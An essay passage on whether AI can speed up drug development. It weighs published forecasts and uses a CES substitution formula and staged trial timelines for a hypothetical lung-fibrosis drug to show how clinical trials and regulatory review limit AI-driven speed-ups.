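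The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the supposed speed limits mostly reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so a future AI that learned at least as efficiently as people wouldn't need decades of driving.

A reader of the AI Futures Project blog who has taught adults to ride motorcycles objected that people start with a lot of existing skill, some of it perhaps inherited. The group replied that an AI that had already learned many other tasks could have the same advantage. That is a reasonable answer for learning to drive.

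Learning quickly helps less with proving that a car is safe. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, however quickly the software had learned. Teenagers can get a license without such proof, but regulators ask for something similar from the makers of a new drug. A company can gather the evidence faster by running more cars or treating more patients at once, and by counting less serious accidents as well as deaths.

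The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, without waiting for hospitals to approve it. But a doctor can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, while a company needs regulators' approval to sell a new drug, even if some doctors already trust it. A country with lighter rules might approve AI-designed drugs sooner, and the results could persuade other countries.

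Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the reply mostly doesn't address their argument. They don't expect AI that improves its own design to overcome the main obstacles, because those obstacles lie outside the AI. They are right that better software doesn't by itself shorten a one-year trial, though it might lead people to accept a shorter one.

Amodei argues that AI could speed up clinical trials, which are slow partly because the drugs being tested don't work very well. He says the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so companies need huge studies to measure the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Drugs with large effects are easier to approve. For example, regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and he thinks about two months would have been enough.

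Moderna took about nine months to get its Covid vaccine from the first volunteer to authorisation. If that had been cut to two months, volunteers could have received both doses, but few would have caught the virus. Regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels, or on trials that deliberately infected people. A treatment with a strong effect can be tested on fewer patients, but researchers still have to wait for infections to occur or for a slow disease to develop.

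### A formula for replacing experiments with thinking

Economists use a **constant elasticity of substitution (CES)** function to describe how well one input can replace another. Here the inputs are thinking, L, and experiments, E. Both start at 1 and have equal weight:

Output = (½L^r + ½E^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Output is the amount of research finished in a year. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E.

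Suppose AI provides 100 times as much thinking and the number of experiments stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the result is:

Output = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with half of the work running 100 times faster. Output can never more than double, however much thinking AI adds. With an elasticity of 1, output rises 10 times, the square root of 100.

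| Elasticity | Output with 100 times as much thinking | Output with unlimited thinking | Experiments needed for the original output, with 100 times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 | 12% |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | 1% |
| 2 | 30 | No limit | None |

The last column shows what each elasticity means for a laboratory. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in thinking lets researchers do the same work with half as many experiments. At 1, they need only a hundredth as many, which seems far too optimistic for clinical trials.

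AI can also increase the number of experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in thinking alone doubles output, while the same increase combined with five times as many experiments raises output to 9.5 times its original level. The faster instruments that Yudkowsky and Soares propose could therefore matter as much as better reasoning.

There seems to be no good estimate of the elasticity for laboratory science or medicine. The closest evidence comes from AI research, where the experiments run on computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well researchers can replace computing power. They found that the two replace each other easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models.

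Even a firm estimate from AI companies might not apply to biology. The elasticity could also change over time, as Amodei's argument implies. Researchers may still need animal tests this year, but AI might help develop a reliable replacement over ten years. Forecasters should therefore try several elasticity values and say which one each forecast uses.

### Published forecasts and how to check them

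Some published forecasts cover AI in general and others cover medicine:

| Who | Date | Forecast | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years, once powerful AI exists | Hard, because nobody has defined a year of progress |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | AI-designed drugs from his company in trials by the end of 2025 | Easy |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | Transformative effects on the economy over decades | Possible, but slow |
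| AI Futures Project | 2025 | AI begins a cycle of improving itself within 2 to 10 years | Depends on the definition |

Hassabis made his forecast as head of the drug company Isomorphic Labs. A year later, he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. The delay is short for drug development, but it shows that even a forecast for the coming year can be wrong.

Some of Amodei's more specific forecasts are easier to check. He thinks AI could reduce cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years, 87% in 100, and 95% in nearly 150. His cancer forecast would therefore require more than the 50 to 100 years of normal progress in his main forecast.

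He also suggests that human lifespan could double, but admits that nobody may be able to confirm this within 5 to 10 years. A treatment that let people live to 150 might need decades of follow-up, unless researchers found an early measurement that reliably predicted lifespan.

Forecasts that are easy to check can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when machines will match human intelligence, which the question defined by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of this by 2040, but even a correct forecast would be little help in predicting when medicine will change.

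Past forecasts suggest that AI's abilities are easier to predict than its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made very accurate predictions about the technology in 2021, but that his predictions about its effects on society were much less accurate. They say he has accepted this.

### Epoch's procedure, applied to a lung drug

The research institute Epoch AI argues that people have thought carefully about how capable AI might become, but not about how difficult particular technologies will be to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published on 7 July, quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch proposes a way to examine such claims:

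1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AI can do, such as how many copies there are, how fast they work and what equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long the AI would take, or what resources it would need.

To counter the objection that such forecasts never work, Epoch cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. It admits that it chose successful forecasts as its examples and that the failures might look worse. It also argues that people can learn something useful without understanding a superhuman AI, because if a billion AIs as good as human experts could develop a technology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

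Epoch doesn't apply the procedure to medicine, but a forecaster can. For example, the task could be to develop a new pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lung disease that rentosertib treats. The pill must reduce the yearly loss of lung capacity by at least 100 ml compared with a placebo, and receive full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

In every AI case, the AI does any computer-based work as well as the best human experts and ten times as fast, in as many copies as the company wants. It can also direct robotic laboratories. The clock starts when the company has chosen a target. The three cases differ in these assumptions:

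- **Low:** Finding the molecule takes 15 months, as at Insilico today. Simulators replace none of the required tests, and hospitals recruit 12 patients a month for the final trial.
- **Middle:** AI needs fewer rounds to find the molecule and removes most of the gaps between trials. Hospitals recruit 24 patients a month.
- **High:** Simulations and cell tests replace most of the laboratory rounds and animal studies. The drug prevents 200 ml of loss a year, Phases 1 and 2 run as one trial, and the FDA reviews the results in two months.

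| Stage (months) | Without AI | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the molecule | 54 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Safety studies and manufacturing | 12 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Phases 1 and 2 | 48 | 42 | 24 | 9 |
| Phase 3 | 39 | 37 | 25 | 16 |
| Review | 12 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| **Total** | **165** | **118** | **75** | **34** |
| **Speed-up of the whole task** | – | **1.4** | **2.2** | **4.9** |

The times without AI for the first three stages come from the 2010 industry model. The Phase 3 times follow from the sample-size formula. A trial needs 288 patients if the drug prevents 100 ml of loss and 72 if it prevents 200 ml. Each patient takes the drug or placebo for a year. The other times are guesses, so the totals show what follows from each set of assumptions, but not how likely those assumptions are to be right.

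In the high case, patients take the drug for about 15 of the 34 months, 12 in Phase 3 and three in the earlier trial. If everything else took no time, the programme would still take 15 months, an 11-fold speed-up.

Measuring the result after six months instead of 12 might not shorten Phase 3. The drug would have prevented only 100 ml of loss by then, so if patients' results varied as much as before, the trial would need 288 patients instead of 72. Recruitment would take 12 months instead of three, and Phase 3 would last 19 months instead of 16.

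These totals also apply only if the first drug works. If it fails at the end of Phase 2 and the company starts again, that adds 69 months in the low case, 42 in the middle and 16 in the high. At today's 29% success rate in Phase 2, testing five drugs at once would give an 82% chance that at least one passes, if their outcomes are independent. That would save time if the company could afford it, but the five trials would compete for patients with a rare disease.

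The high case also depends on regulators accepting less evidence about safety. Only 36 patients would take the drug in Phase 3, so a side effect that harms one patient in 50 would have almost an even chance of not appearing in that trial. Regulators might accept this for such a deadly disease if the company kept monitoring patients after approval. They would be much less likely to accept it for a pill that healthy people take for decades.
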